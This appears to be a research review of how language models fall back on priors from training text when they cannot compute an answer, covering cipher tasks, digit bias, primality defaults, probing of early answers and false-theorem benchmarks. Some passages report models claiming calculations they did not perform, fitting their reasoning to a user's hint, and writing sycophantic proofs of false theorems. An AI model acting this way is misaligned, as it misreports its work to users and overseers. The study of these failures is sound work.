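Reasoning helped every model on every task. The benefit for GPT-5.6 Sol may be larger than measured, because its "off" setting was the provider's minimal reasoning level and may have allowed a little reasoning.

Longer runs hurt reasoned answers much more consistently than direct ones. On the Python programs, switching from the short to the long input turned 339 correct reasoned answers into wrong ones and only 26 wrong ones into correct ones. With reasoning off, the counts were 189 and 121. One explanation is that many correct direct answers were guesses at a likely output, and a guess does not get harder as the run gets longer. DeepSeek and Qwen almost never got the variables right without reasoning, which fits this explanation because several exact values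 are much harder to guess than a short output. However, the two inputs also differ in the size of the numbers and the length of the answer, so Chen and colleagues do not attribute the drop to run length alone.

Even when the models could reason, GPT-5.6 Sol answered only 6 of 120 questions correctly on 30 inputs to a single routine from a widely used network analysis library, and the other models answered none.

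### Confidence in the predicted output

Low accuracy alone does not show that a prior is bad, since even the best quick guess at a remote digit of π is right only a tenth of the time. A prior should be judged by whether the model is less confident in predictions that are more likely to be wrong.

In *Open the Oyster*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked models to predict program outputs and estimate the probability that each answer was correct. On CRUXEval, DeepSeek-Chat, which has no reasoning mode, had a Brier score of 0.257, slightly worse than the 0.25 it would have got by giving every answer a 50% probability. DeepSeek-Reasoner, a related model that reasons before answering, scored 0.017.

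Wang and colleagues also report a skill score that depends on a model's average stated confidence, so that average can be worked out from the score. It is about 90% for DeepSeek-Chat and 98% for DeepSeek-Reasoner. If each model's confidence hardly varied between questions, the Brier scores imply that DeepSeek-Chat was right about 70% of the time and DeepSeek-Reasoner about 98%. On this reading, reasoning raised confidence by 8 points and accuracy by 28, so calibration improved mostly because accuracy rose to match confidence that had been too high. Differences in the two models' training may account for part of the gap.

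Wang and colleagues' figures for "expected calibration error", 0.337 and 0.038, are not comparable with those in most other studies, because they average the gap between confidence and correctness on each question without sorting the answers into bins. A model that gives 70% confidence on every question and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its error by this measure is 0.42. If it gave 100% confidence every time, its error would fall to 0.30. The measure can therefore reward overconfidence. When Wang and colleagues prompted DeepSeek-Chat to suppose that its answer was wrong and then reconsider its confidence, its Brier score improved to 0.194, but its error by their measure rose to 0.388.

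Reasoning did not fix calibration on every task. When DeepSeek-Reasoner predicted which line of a program would run next, its Brier score was 0.232, only slightly better than the 0.25 it would have got by always saying 50%.

An agent needs to predict the results of its actions well enough to choose between them. *Code Owns the Simulation, Jev Owns the Evaluation* (2026) tested this in Jev, the model that returns a probability instead of text. Among other settings, it used ALFWorld, a simulated household in which an agent gives written commands. At steps where the obvious command was misleading, Jev chose a command that mentioned the task 89% of the time, compared with an expected 12%. When ordinary code added a correct prediction of each command's result to the input, Jev chose correctly in 98% of cases. Jev could judge results it was given, but it could not both predict and judge them in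 a single step. The code made its predictions using an exact copy of the simulated household, which a real agent may not have. The computation needed also grows quickly when looking several commands ahead, so an agent with a long plan will still have to guess some of the results.

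## What a model falls back on when it has not worked out the answer

When models predicted program output without reasoning, some of their correct answers were probably guesses at a common result. A network that has done only part of a calculation can still use that part and guess the rest from the frequencies it learned from text.

### Combining a partial calculation with a prior

Suppose a language model has to give a direct answer to a sum and has narrowed the possibilities to 12 and 17. In its training text, 12 is four times as common as 17 after questions of this kind. Bayes' theorem combines the two sources of information by multiplying odds:

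odds of 12 against 17 = odds from the calculation × odds from text.

If the calculation favours neither number, its odds are 1 to 1. The combined odds are then 4 to 1 in favour of 12, and the model outputs 12 in 80% of cases. If the calculation favours 17 by 99 to 1, the combined odds are 99 to 4 in favour of 17, and the model outputs 17 in about 96% of cases.

The prior therefore matters most when the calculation is weak. The table assumes that the calculation always favours the correct answer, and shows how often the model would be right depending on how strongly it does so.

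| Odds from the calculation for the right answer | Right when the answer is 12 | Right when the answer is 17 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 80% | 20% |
| 4 to 1 | 94% | 50% |
| 99 to 1 | 99.7% | 96% |

Whether the prior helps depends on the questions. Suppose the model's calculation favours the right answer by 4 to 1, so the model would be right 80% of the time without a prior. The prior raises its accuracy to 85% if 12 is the answer to four in five questions, as in the training text, but lowers it to 72% if 12 and 17 are the answer equally often.

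McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, used the same theorem to predict where language models would fail. The probability of an output given an input is proportional to

P(input | output) × P(output).

A task such as decoding a cipher has only one correct output. The first factor should be zero for every other output, so how common the correct one is in ordinary text should make no difference. But a network estimates the first factor imperfectly, so several outputs remain possible, and the second factor, how common each one is in text, influences which one the network produces. McCoy and colleagues predict that networks will behave as if they compute the two factors separately, whether or not they actually do, and will be less accurate when the right answer is improbable text.

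The formula does not explain every wrong answer. In *The Detection-Extraction Gap* (2026), researchers interrupted models partway through their reasoning and forced them to answer. In 30% of the failures, the model gave a recognisable intermediate result, such as a partial sum. For example, a model interrupted while working out (3 + 4) × 5 might answer 7 because it has just calculated 3 + 4, not because 7 is common in text.

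### A preference for small digits

Numbers in ordinary text start with small digits more often than with large ones. According to Benford's law, the probability that a number starts with the digit d is log₁₀(1 + 1/d), which is about 30% for 1 and less than 5% for 9. *Benford's Curse* (Shao, Lu and Yang, 2025) investigated whether language models learn this pattern and reproduce it in their arithmetic mistakes.

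They first counted digits in Olmo-Mix-1124, a public collection of 22.4 terabytes of training text, and found a strong skew towards small digits that closely followed Benford's law. They then built a test of seven tasks, including multiplication, simple equations and continuing a sequence, with more than 1,000 questions per task. The digits 0 to 9 are equally common in the correct answers, so a model that produces too many 1s cannot be copying the pattern of those answers.

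All the models that Shao and colleagues tested produced too many small digits. In Mistral-7B's answers, 1 often made up more than 12% of the digits, and 8 and 9 were much too rare. When Mistral's answer was wrong, the first digit that differed from the correct answer was skewed even more strongly towards small values, and the distribution of these digits came close to Benford's law. The formula predicts this, because a wrong digit suggests that the calculation gave little guidance at that point.

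The preference also affected a task that hardly needs arithmetic. Shao and colleagues asked a Llama model to double the last number in a list, so it first had to identify that number. When the list ended in 2.95, 1.81, 8.26, the model picked 1.81 instead of 8.26, but when the list ended in 7.43, 8.51, 1.05, it correctly picked 1.05.

To find where the preference arises, they applied the *logit lens* to questions on which the model was unsure. This technique converts the activations at an intermediate layer into the token probabilities the model would produce if it stopped there. Large digits gained probability gradually from the earlier layers on, while 1 gained most of its probability in the last few layers. Even when 1, 3 and 6 were equally likely at a given layer, the probability of 1 rose fastest after it.

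Each layer of these networks has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. In the late layers, the preference for particular digits closely followed the output of the feed-forward blocks. Shao and colleagues scored every neuron in these blocks by how strongly it promotes each digit. The combined scores had a correlation of 0.949 with the digit frequencies in text that AI2 collected for OLMo. This correlation is based on only ten digits, and the OLMo text is only a substitute for the training data of the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral models.

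Shao and colleagues then switched off the 0.01% of neurons that most strongly promoted the digit 1, but only while the model was writing digits. This made 1s less frequent in all 16 combinations of four models and four tasks. It also corrected some mistakes. One model had reduced an equation to −5240 = 524p and then miscopied −5240 as −5241. With the neurons off, it copied the number correctly.

But accuracy hardly changed. It rose in 11 of the 16 combinations, fell in four and stayed the same in one, with an average gain of 0.16 percentage points. The results for Qwen2.5-7B show why. The last column can be calculated from the two before it.

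| Task | Share of 1s, before and after | Wrong answers that became right | Change in accuracy | Right answers that became wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluating a formula | 16.5% → 14.9% | 3.5% | +1.2 | 2.3% |
| Solving an equation | 15.9% → 14.1% | 5.1% | +0.7 | 4.4% |
| Nearest whole-number root | 16.3% → 13.5% | 5.0% | −0.8 | 5.8% |
| Next term of a sequence | 14.1% → 12.4% | 4.7% | +1.3 | 3.4% |

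Shao and colleagues argue that the corrections are unlikely to be coincidental, and that the preference for small digits therefore causes some of the errors. But the change made almost as many right answers wrong as it made wrong answers right, which is what any disturbance to an unreliable calculation would be expected to do. The formula suggests another reason accuracy barely changed. If the calculation cannot distinguish 12 from 17, removing the prior changes the model's accuracy on the two answers from 80% and 20% to 50% each, so the average stays at 50%. In that case, the prior affects which mistakes the model makes, but only a better calculation would reduce the number of mistakes.

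The experiment shows that these neurons influence which digits a model writes, but it does not establish that the digit counts in the training text produced the neurons. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that proving this would require changing the training data. They tested only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

### Probable and improbable sentences

McCoy and colleagues found a similar effect with whole sentences in 2023. One of their tasks was to decode rot-13, a cipher that shifts each letter 13 places along the alphabet. The procedure is the same for every message, so a person who can apply it should decode all of them equally well. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the messages correctly when the answer was an ordinary sentence and 13% when it was an improbable string of words.

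The researchers made the improbable answers from 100 sentences on a news site. They replaced some words with unlikely ones, keeping the same number of letters and tokens, and then shuffled nearly all the words, so the improbable sentences were no longer than the ordinary ones.

GPT-4's wrong answers were often more natural than the right ones. When it decoded a cipher that shifts each letter by 12 places, which is much rarer online than the 13-place shift (rot-13), it answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet" instead of "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning." It reversed a list of words correctly 97% of the time when the result was an ordinary sentence and 53% of the time when it was an improbable one. When it counted 29 letters, it answered 30, which appears in text much more often. The journal version, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models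 are shaped* (2024), extended the tests to Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0 and found the same sensitivity to how probable the answer was.

The sequel, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), repeated four of the tasks with o1-preview, an early OpenAI model that reasons before it answers. The model did much better on the cipher, but its accuracy still ranged from 47% on the least probable answers to 92% on the most probable. On all four tasks, it also tended to use more reasoning tokens when the answer was improbable.

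Converting these figures to odds gives a rough check on the formula. The odds of a correct answer were about 7 times as high for probable sentences as for improbable ones with GPT-4, and about 13 times as high with o1-preview. With only about 100 sentences of each kind, these two ratios are not clearly different. The formula predicts similar ratios, because better calculation raises the odds for every answer without changing the odds from text. So o1-preview seems to have done better because it calculated better, while probable text influenced it at least as much as it influenced GPT-4.

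McCoy and colleagues suggest two ways probable text could still influence a reasoning model. The model may drift towards common wording as it writes out its reasoning, or it may favour a line of reasoning because it leads to a plausible-looking answer.

### Tests on newer models

Later cipher tests give similar results. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (Musawi and Lu, 2025) used 25 texts of English words and 25 of random nonsense words. The table gives GPT-4o's accuracy.

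| | Shift of 3 | Shift of 6 | Shift of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding into English | 100% | 80% | 68% |
| Decoding into nonsense | 28% | 40% | 32% |
| Encoding English | 64% | 0% | 0% |
| Encoding nonsense | 4% | 0% | 4% |

Musawi and Lu attribute the gaps to memorisation, since a shift of 3 is the most common online and GPT-4o may have seen many English words encoded with it. Memorisation fits the encoding results well. Encoded text looks like gibberish whether or not the original was English, so a preference for probable text could not explain the gap between 64% and 4%. Memorisation is a weaker explanation for decoding at shifts of 6 and 9, where GPT-4o was still about twice as accurate on English. A prior that favours English output would explain that gap, but nonsense words also split into more unusual tokens, which may make them harder to write correctly.

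GPT-4o could produce the correct procedure. Its table of letter substitutions was correct every time, and all the decoding programs it wrote gave the right answer when Musawi and Lu ran them. An agent that can run its own code would therefore not need to guess here.

Reasoning models sometimes rejected a correct result because it looked wrong. QwQ-32B repeatedly questioned its decoded text because it was not English, and ran out of tokens before giving an answer. DeepSeek-R1 raised the same doubts about the one nonsense message that Musawi and Lu tried, but eventually decoded it correctly.

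In *CipherBank*, Li, Pei and colleagues (2025) gave 18 models, including o1 and DeepSeek-R1, messages in nine ciphers. They noticed that models often decoded part of a message and filled in the rest from context, sometimes writing a synonym of the correct word. When they added noise to the 40 most predictable messages, accuracy fell from 59% to 25% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 24% to 6% for o1-mini.

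Nobody appears to have published results from repeating these cipher tests on the leading models of late 2026, but researchers have found related effects in other tasks this year. In *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?*, Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026) gave eight models probability problems. The models averaged 96% accuracy on standard exercises and 59% on problems where the intuitive answer is wrong. Accuracy also fell by more than 20% when the researchers disguised a problem's usual wording. The models may have partly relied on recognising famous puzzles and recalling their answers, though a disguised puzzle can also be harder to understand.

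*BrainBench* (2026) reports a similar failure outside mathematics. People usually walk to nearby places, and models tend to recommend walking even to a car wash, although the car has to be there. Average accuracy on questions of this type was 40%.

A guess can also be right, which makes it hard to detect. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) examined the written reasoning of models on counting tasks. Of 80 correct answers on inputs larger than the models could reliably count, 30 came with reasoning that contained no counting. A researcher who looked only at accuracy would have credited the models with 80 successful counts. The 30 answers may not all have been guesses, since the models may have done some counting internally and some providers show only a summary of the reasoning.

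### A change of default on prime numbers

Primality questions have only two answers, so a model's default is easier to see. In an example from *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025), an open model had to state immediately whether 10,463 is prime and, if not, factorise it. The number is prime, but the model answered "No" and gave the factorisation 103 × 101. That product is 10,403, which differs from 10,463 in one digit, so the model may have recalled the factors of a similar-looking number.

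In 2023, a larger set of such questions led to a public dispute about whether GPT-4 was getting worse. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, asked the March and June versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 whether each of 500 numbers was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4% to 86.8%.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) objected in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that all 500 numbers in the test were prime, so a model could score 100% by always answering "prime". They tested the models on 500 composite numbers and found that GPT-4 had almost always guessed "prime" in March and almost always guessed "composite" in June. GPT-3.5 had changed in the opposite direction. They concluded that the models' behaviour had changed but found no evidence that the models had lost ability.

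The March version of GPT-4 appeared to work out its answers. When asked whether 19,997 was prime, it listed the possible prime divisors and stated that none of them divided the number, without doing any of the divisions. The June version usually just answered yes or no, even though the prompt told it to think step by step.

Chen and colleagues later added 500 composite numbers to their test. GPT-4's accuracy on the new set was 84.0% in March and 51.1% in June. They report that 99.7% of the June answers were "composite", the sum of 49.9% and 48.8%, but those figures add up to 98.7%. The mistake seems to be in the total. If 49.9% of all the answers were composites correctly identified and 48.8% were primes wrongly called composite, only 1.2% were primes correctly identified, and 49.9% plus 1.2% is the reported accuracy of 51.1%. GPT-4 would then have identified 2.4% of the primes, the same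 as in the original test.

The March figures suggest that GPT-4 was not only guessing. If it still recognised 97.6% of the primes, its overall accuracy of 84.0% means that it recognised 70.4% of the composites. Yet it called nearly all of Narayanan and Kapoor's composites prime. They had left out numbers with a factor below 30 so that a model could not succeed by looking at the last digit, whereas about 82% of all composites between 1,000 and 20,000 are divisible by 2, 3 or 5. GPT-4 may have noticed these small factors when a number had them and fallen back on "prime" when it didn't, as the formula would predict.

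Which version was better depends on the numbers tested. About 11% of the integers between 1,000 and 20,000 are prime, so we can estimate how each version would have done on integers drawn at random from that range.

| Numbers in the test | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | Always answering "composite" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primes only | 97.6% | 2.4% | 0% |
| Half primes, half composites | 84.0% | 51.1% | 50% |
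| Random integers (estimate) | 73% | 89% | 89% |

The June version would have looked like a clear improvement if tested on random integers, although it did no better than a rule that ignores the number. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that later training may have included more questions about primes for one version and more about composites for the other. If so, a model's default answer depends on its later training as well as on the text it first learned from, and a routine update can reverse it.

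### Choosing the right comparison

A probability based on frequency depends on a *reference class*, the set of cases that someone treats as similar. About one in ten integers near 17,077, one of Chen and colleagues' numbers, is prime, so "composite" is a good default for a random integer of that size. On a test with equal numbers of primes and composites, the same default is no better than guessing at random.

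A person who asks about 17,077 has probably not picked it at random. As with 10,403, ruling out small divisors raises the probability that it is prime. About 65% of integers around that size with no prime factor below 30 are prime, so "prime" becomes the better default. Each class of integers has its own proportion of primes, so the right prior for 17,077 depends on how much checking we count as already done.

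Conjectures raise the same difficulty. Mathematicians usually propose only statements that have survived some checking, so the fraction of all possible statements that are true is a poor guide to the fraction of conjectures that are true.

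## Whether reasoning corrects the first guess, and whether it steers action

A bad default does little harm if the model then works out the right answer. GPT-4's habit of calling numbers composite would not have mattered if the model had then done the divisions. A default matters if the model uses its written reasoning only to defend that default, or has to act before reaching a result.

### Reading the answer before the reasoning starts

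Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked for an early answer inside five open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. The models answered two-choice questions about whether a statement about history contains an anachronism, a social interaction is acceptable, a sentence about sports is plausible, or a conclusion follows from its premises. Each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and the model then wrote its reasoning, followed by its answer.

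The probe used the activations at that final colon, before the model had written anything. For each kind of question, the researchers took 500 examples and averaged the activations separately for those the model went on to answer "yes" and those it answered "no". The difference between the two averages gives a direction,

w = μ_yes − μ_no.

For a new question, the probe measures how closely the activations at the colon point along w, and a closer match predicts "yes". The probe therefore predicts the answer the model will give, whether or not that answer is correct.

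The table shows the results for Gemma 2 9B.

| Task | AUROC of the probe | Accuracy, direct answer | Accuracy after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.999 | 87.4% | 87.8% |
| Social interactions | 0.996 | 89.8% | 88.6% |
| Sports sentences | 0.956 | 77.8% | 89.0% |
| Logical deduction | 0.878 | 65.4% | 89.6% |

Where reasoning hardly changed accuracy, the probe could predict the final answer almost perfectly. It did worst on logical deduction, with an AUROC of 0.688 to 0.878 across the five models. On that task, reasoning must have corrected the answer to at least 24% of the questions. Logical deduction is the only one of the four tasks that concerns logical facts, and none of the four is mathematical.

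To test whether the direction affects the answer, Cox and colleagues added a multiple of w to the activations at every token the model wrote after the prompt. They pushed towards "no" on questions the model had correctly answered "yes", and towards "yes" on those it had correctly answered "no". For comparison, they pushed equally hard in random directions at right angles to w. The comparison matters because a strong push in any direction can wreck the reasoning and leave the model guessing, which reverses about half of the answers to yes-or-no questions. Pushing along w reversed more answers than the random pushes did, and the gap was clearest in the two largest models.

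The written reasoning often changed to fit the new answer. On a question about the footballer Lionel Messi, the model normally stated a true premise and answered correctly. When the researchers pushed it towards "yes", it wrote that Messi is a basketball player and concluded that the sentence was plausible. In other cases the premises stayed true, but the model drew a conclusion that didn't follow from them.

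Cox and colleagues acknowledge that the push also acted on the tokens in which the model stated its answer, so it may partly have made the word itself more likely. They also tested one model trained to reason at length. They could read its answer early to some extent but could rarely change it by steering. In the smaller models, the early answers could also change during reasoning. When the researchers replaced the reasoning with a version containing a mistake, every model changed its answer on more than half of the anachronism questions they tried.

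### A settled answer or the next word

Another problem is that a probe placed partway through the reasoning may detect only what the model is about to write. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested this with artificial puzzles in which a model applies rules to find the right one of several candidates. They chose positions just before the model first named a wrong candidate, when it had not yet named the right one. They trained two probes on the same activations, one to predict the candidate the model would name next and the other to predict its final answer.

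For Qwen3.5-4B, the probe for the next candidate was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 23.4% by chance. The probe for the final answer was right 22.1% of the time, with chance at 18.6%. Results for Llama 3.1 8B were similar. The final answer became readable only as Qwen was about to write it in its conclusion. The probe's accuracy rose from 18% sixteen tokens before that point to 39% four tokens before and 86% one token before. Qwen solved nearly 99% of these puzzles, yet the probe found no sign of the answer at the end of the prompt, so Qwen probably worked out the answers while writing.

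A different experiment by the same team gave the opposite result. Qwen3-8B answered questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The probe for the final answer beat its baseline by 63 percentage points, and the probe for the next option letter beat its baseline by 23. The first probe could read the final answer even before the model had referred to any option. Han and colleagues can't say what caused the reversal, because the model, task, probe and positions all changed between the experiments.

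These results cast more doubt on probes placed in the middle of the reasoning than on Cox and colleagues' probe, which reads the colon just before the reasoning starts, where the next word is unlikely to be the answer. They do bear on Cox and colleagues' steering experiment, which kept steering until the model had written its answer. Han and colleagues' own steering test failed a basic check, because it changed none of 400 answers even when they steered at the place where the model writes its answer, so it isn't evidence for or against an early decision. In an exploratory test, they replaced the activations before one candidate's name with those from before another's. The model then named the other candidate next in 70% of cases, but its final answer changed in only 0.5%.

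### Where reasoning changes the answer

How much an early answer matters seems to depend on how much work the question needs. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) interrupted the reasoning of two large models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, at many points. At each point they predicted the final answer by using a probe, by forcing the model to answer at once, and by asking another model to judge from the text so far.

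On MMLU, where most questions test recall, the probe did well from the beginning, long before the text revealed the answer. On GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually. To compare the tests, Boppana and colleagues calculated the average difference between the rates at which the probe's and the text reader's accuracy rose. A gap near zero means the answer appeared in the activations and in the text at a similar rate. For DeepSeek-R1, the gap was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. The contrast was smaller for GPT-OSS-120B, at 0.435 and 0.227.

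Visible changes of mind also tended to reflect real uncertainty. DeepSeek-R1 reconsidered, backtracked or announced a realisation in 2.0% of steps in responses where the probe's confidence stayed at or above 90%, compared with 4.5% of steps in its other responses.

In one of their examples, DeepSeek-R1 was asked what `print tuple[0]` outputs in Python 3. The line is a syntax error in Python 3, but the model initially favoured the option that would be right in Python 2, and the probe's confidence in that option rose to 90% as the model went through the choices. At step 38 the model considered how the two versions differ, and both its written reasoning and the probe switched to a different option.

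Reasoning makes much larger corrections to the first guess on mathematical exercises. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (Mehrafarin and Konstas, 2026) compared direct and reasoned answers on 25 tasks, including GSM8K, a set of school word problems.

| Accuracy | Llama 3.1 8B, direct | Llama 3.1 8B, reasoned | Qwen 2.5 7B, direct | Qwen 2.5 7B, reasoned |
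|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 9% | 85% | 20% | 90% |
| Multistep arithmetic | 0% | 66% | 2% | 89% |
| True-or-false expressions | 58% | 84% | 72% | 95% |
| General knowledge (StrategyQA) | 64% | 75% | 69% | 74% |
| Film recommendations | 63% | 53% | 66% | 60% |

First guesses are right 9% of the time and reasoned answers are right 85% of the time, so the first guess cannot determine the final answer. But on film recommendations, both models did better without reasoning.

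Mehrafarin and Konstas also got Llama to answer well with very little writing. Rotating a single set of activations at the end of the direct prompt raised its average accuracy over the 25 tasks from 46% to 85%, above the 69% it reached by reasoning. But they found the rotation for each question using activations from Llama's reasoning on that question, which they selected by checking which ones led to the correct answer, so the gain doesn't show that Llama knew the answers before reasoning. When they averaged the rotations over a whole task, accuracy fell back to 46%.

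A model could still write correct steps and ignore them. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested this by putting an error into one step and deleting the steps after it. They then measured the model's lead L, which is how far the score of the correct answer's first token exceeds that of its closest rival. The percentage lost is

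100 × (L_clean − L_corrupt) / |L_clean|.

On GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B both lost more than 96% of their lead, so their answers depended heavily on the written working. Part of the loss may come from deleting steps rather than from the error. On PrOntoQA, a set of logic puzzles, Llama lost 84% and DeepSeek-Coder 21%, while Gemma 2 9B's lead grew by 52.5%. Gemma solved 99% of these puzzles, apparently without needing the reasoning it wrote. Ye and colleagues used only questions that the models had answered correctly, so their results don't show how often reasoning fails to correct a wrong first guess.

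All these exercises have short solutions. A model that can't complete a calculation can still write something that looks like one.

### Working backwards from a hint

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) compares two cases in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When a problem required the square root of 0.64, the researchers could see the model working out the square root of 64 internally. When a problem required the cosine of 23,423, which the model could not easily calculate, it wrote that it had done the calculation, but the researchers found no evidence that it had.

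In another version, the user suggested that the final answer was 4. The model had to multiply the cosine by 5 to get that answer, so it gave the cosine as 0.8. The correct value is about 0.755 if the angle is in radians. The researchers traced the 0.8 back to the suggested 4 and the coming multiplication by 5. Suppressing either one inside the model moved its value for the cosine away from 0.8. When they changed the user's suggestion, the model's working led to the new number instead.

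The case shows that when a model cannot do a calculation, it can write its reasoning to fit an answer it already has. It is a single example in an older model, and Anthropic notes that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation. The answer came from the user's hint, but a model's own guess might have the same effect. Researchers could test this by leaving out the hint and changing the guess inside the model.

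### Asking models to prove false theorems

Asking a model to prove a false theorem tests what it does with a wrong claim over a much longer piece of work. *BrokenMath* (Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2025) altered problems from 2025 mathematics competitions to make them false but plausible. For example, one original problem asks for a proof that a certain polynomial has a nonreal root, and the altered version asks for a proof that it has none. A former International Mathematical Olympiad medallist checked and refined the 504 altered problems.

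When given a true statement that had been altered to make it false, GPT-5 accepted it and offered a proof in 29% of cases, the lowest rate among ten models. DeepSeek-V3.1 did so in 70%. On problems that required a full proof, the rate was usually higher if the model had also failed to solve the original, true version.

| Model | False proofs where it solved the original | False proofs where it did not |
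|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 21.5% | 47.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 42.4% | 43.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 57.3% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 55.6% | 83.5% |

A model that understands a problem less well has less evidence against the false version, so a tendency to accept theorems would show more often. GPT-OSS-120B doesn't fit this explanation, since it gave false proofs at nearly the same rate whether or not it could solve the true version. Even GPT-5 gave a false proof for about a fifth of the problems whose true versions it could solve.

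*Beyond Benchmarks* repeats the test with 87 altered statements from research papers of early 2026. A model passes if it identifies the statement as false or reports that it can't prove the statement. GPT-5.5 passed 71.7% of the time, GPT-5.4 37.7%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 16.2% and Claude Opus 4.6 4.5%. These were leading models in spring 2026, and the improvement from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 suggests that the weakness can shrink quickly.

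A model can recognise that a theorem is false and still respond badly. *QEDBENCH* (2026) includes a false theorem about minimum spanning trees, which connect all the points of a network using links with the smallest total weight. According to the expert graders, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to prove it using made-up facts or an incomplete list of cases. GPT-5 Pro recognised that the theorem was false, but then offered a proof of a different false claim.

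### Deference, evidence and belief

A model that writes a false proof may have done what the user asked without judging whether the theorem was true, so the proof doesn't show that the model believed the theorem.

The request can also change what a reasonable model should believe, because people seldom ask for proofs of false statements. Suppose 99% of the theorems that users want proved are true, and a model finds evidence that favours "false" by 10 to 1. The combined odds are

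99 × 1/10 = 9.9 to 1 in favour of the theorem,

or a probability of about 91%. If the model had expected half of the theorems to be false, the same evidence would leave a probability of only 9%. Accepting a false theorem can therefore come from a prior that suits ordinary requests and fails on a test made entirely of exceptions.

Petrov and colleagues ran two experiments that help separate these explanations. In one, they edited the conversation so that the model appeared to have proposed the false theorem itself. False proofs became up to 15.6 percentage points more common. Deference to the user's opinion would not predict this increase. However, the user still asked for the proof, and the model may have been trying to stay consistent with what it appeared to have said.

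In the other experiment, models were told to check that the statement was correct before trying to prove it. DeepSeek-V3.1's rate of false proofs fell by 34.1 percentage points, to about 36%. It could evidently have caught many of the errors but had not looked for them, so these failures don't reflect a firm belief in the theorem. DeepSeek mostly repaired the statement silently and proved the corrected version. Having Qwen3-4B repeatedly review and revise its own proofs helped less, lowering its rate from 55.6% to 43.1%.

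Stated confidence did little to help find the bad proofs. Petrov and colleagues took 16 replies to each problem and picked one based on the model's stated confidence. Picking the least confident reply lowered Qwen3-235B's rate by 6.4 points, but the other selections they tried made little difference or made things worse.

Cheng, Dai and Sun (2026), in *Euston*, measured a model's verdicts separately from how readily it wrote proofs. They trained an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek on 6,052 statements from mathematics papers, half of them true and half altered to be false, and rewarded it only for a correct verdict of "True" or "False". They tested its verdicts on 400 new statements, also half true and half false. They then asked the model to prove 61 false statements from the research-level benchmark, and scored it on the same statements under a separate "disprove" protocol.

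| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| False statements it called false | 38.0% | 79.0% |
| True statements it called false | 38.5% | 51.5% |
| Score on the 61 false statements, "disprove" protocol | 40.4% | 86.9% |
| Score on the same statements when asked to prove them | 14.6% | 19.5% |

Before training, the model ran out of space on 38% of the statements without giving a verdict. It was right on 47.6% of the others, which is no better than guessing. After training, it could tell true statements from false ones to some extent, but it rejected about half of the true ones.

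The last two rows matter most for the question of action. Training made the model much more likely to call statements false, but hardly changed what it did when asked for a proof. The gain of 4.9 points has a 95% interval from −2.7 to 12.9, so it could be zero. If the verdicts express the model's beliefs, those beliefs had little influence on its behaviour here.

The training may instead have taught the model what to write when asked for a verdict, without changing any belief it uses elsewhere. Or the instruction to write a proof may have overridden a change in belief. Cheng and colleagues' experiment can't distinguish these possibilities. A larger model might also connect its verdicts to its actions more closely.

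### How much this says about goals

In all the false-theorem tests, the user chose what the model should try to show. If a logical prior steers goals, the effect would be easier to see in tasks where the model chooses what to attempt. The models in Jenne and colleagues' study could either prove or refute each conjecture and often proposed counterexamples, so they evidently don't look only for proofs. But the finished answers don't show how the models divided their effort, or whether they gave up too early on the conjectures they expected to be true.

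Tasks that an agent wrongly abandons as impossible are also easy to miss. In the study by Khaitan and colleagues, the model listed only conjectures it thought it had a good chance of settling, so any it wrongly dismissed as hopeless would not have appeared in the data. To detect these mistakes, researchers need to give the agent tasks they know are possible and record which ones it declines or abandons.

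The strongest causal evidence that confidence affects a choice is still Kumaran and colleagues' steering experiment, but it used remembered facts, and the model's only decision was whether to answer. Cox and colleagues changed models' answers and the reasoning behind them, also mostly on questions the models could answer without much work. On mathematical exercises, reasoning usually replaced the first guess. The case for a hidden prior that steers an agent's goals therefore rests mainly on the argument about facts that reasoning can't settle, and these experiments hardly tested such facts.

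### An experiment that changes only the belief

A direct test would change what a model believes about a hard computation and nothing else. Researchers could write programs that each take a starting number, scramble it a billion times by a fixed rule and print "yes" or "no". They could learn every answer by running the programs on an ordinary computer, but a model without tools would have to guess.

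The researchers would then train two copies of the same model on reports of earlier runs. The programs print "yes" in 70% of one copy's reports and 30% of the other's. The reports can all be genuine if the researchers choose which runs to include. They would not mention bets, payoffs or goals. A third copy would read similar reports about unrelated programs, to show what the extra training does by itself.

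Each copy would then choose between a certain payoff c and a gamble that pays 1 if a new program from the family prints "yes". As in the earlier examples with P(S), a copy that maximises its expected payoff should take the gamble whenever the probability it assigns to "yes" is above c. If training has moved the probabilities all the way to 0.7 and 0.3, one copy should switch to the certain payoff when c passes 0.7 and the other when c passes 0.3. The researchers would also ask each copy for its probability in separate sessions, using several readouts, and compare the answers with the switching points.

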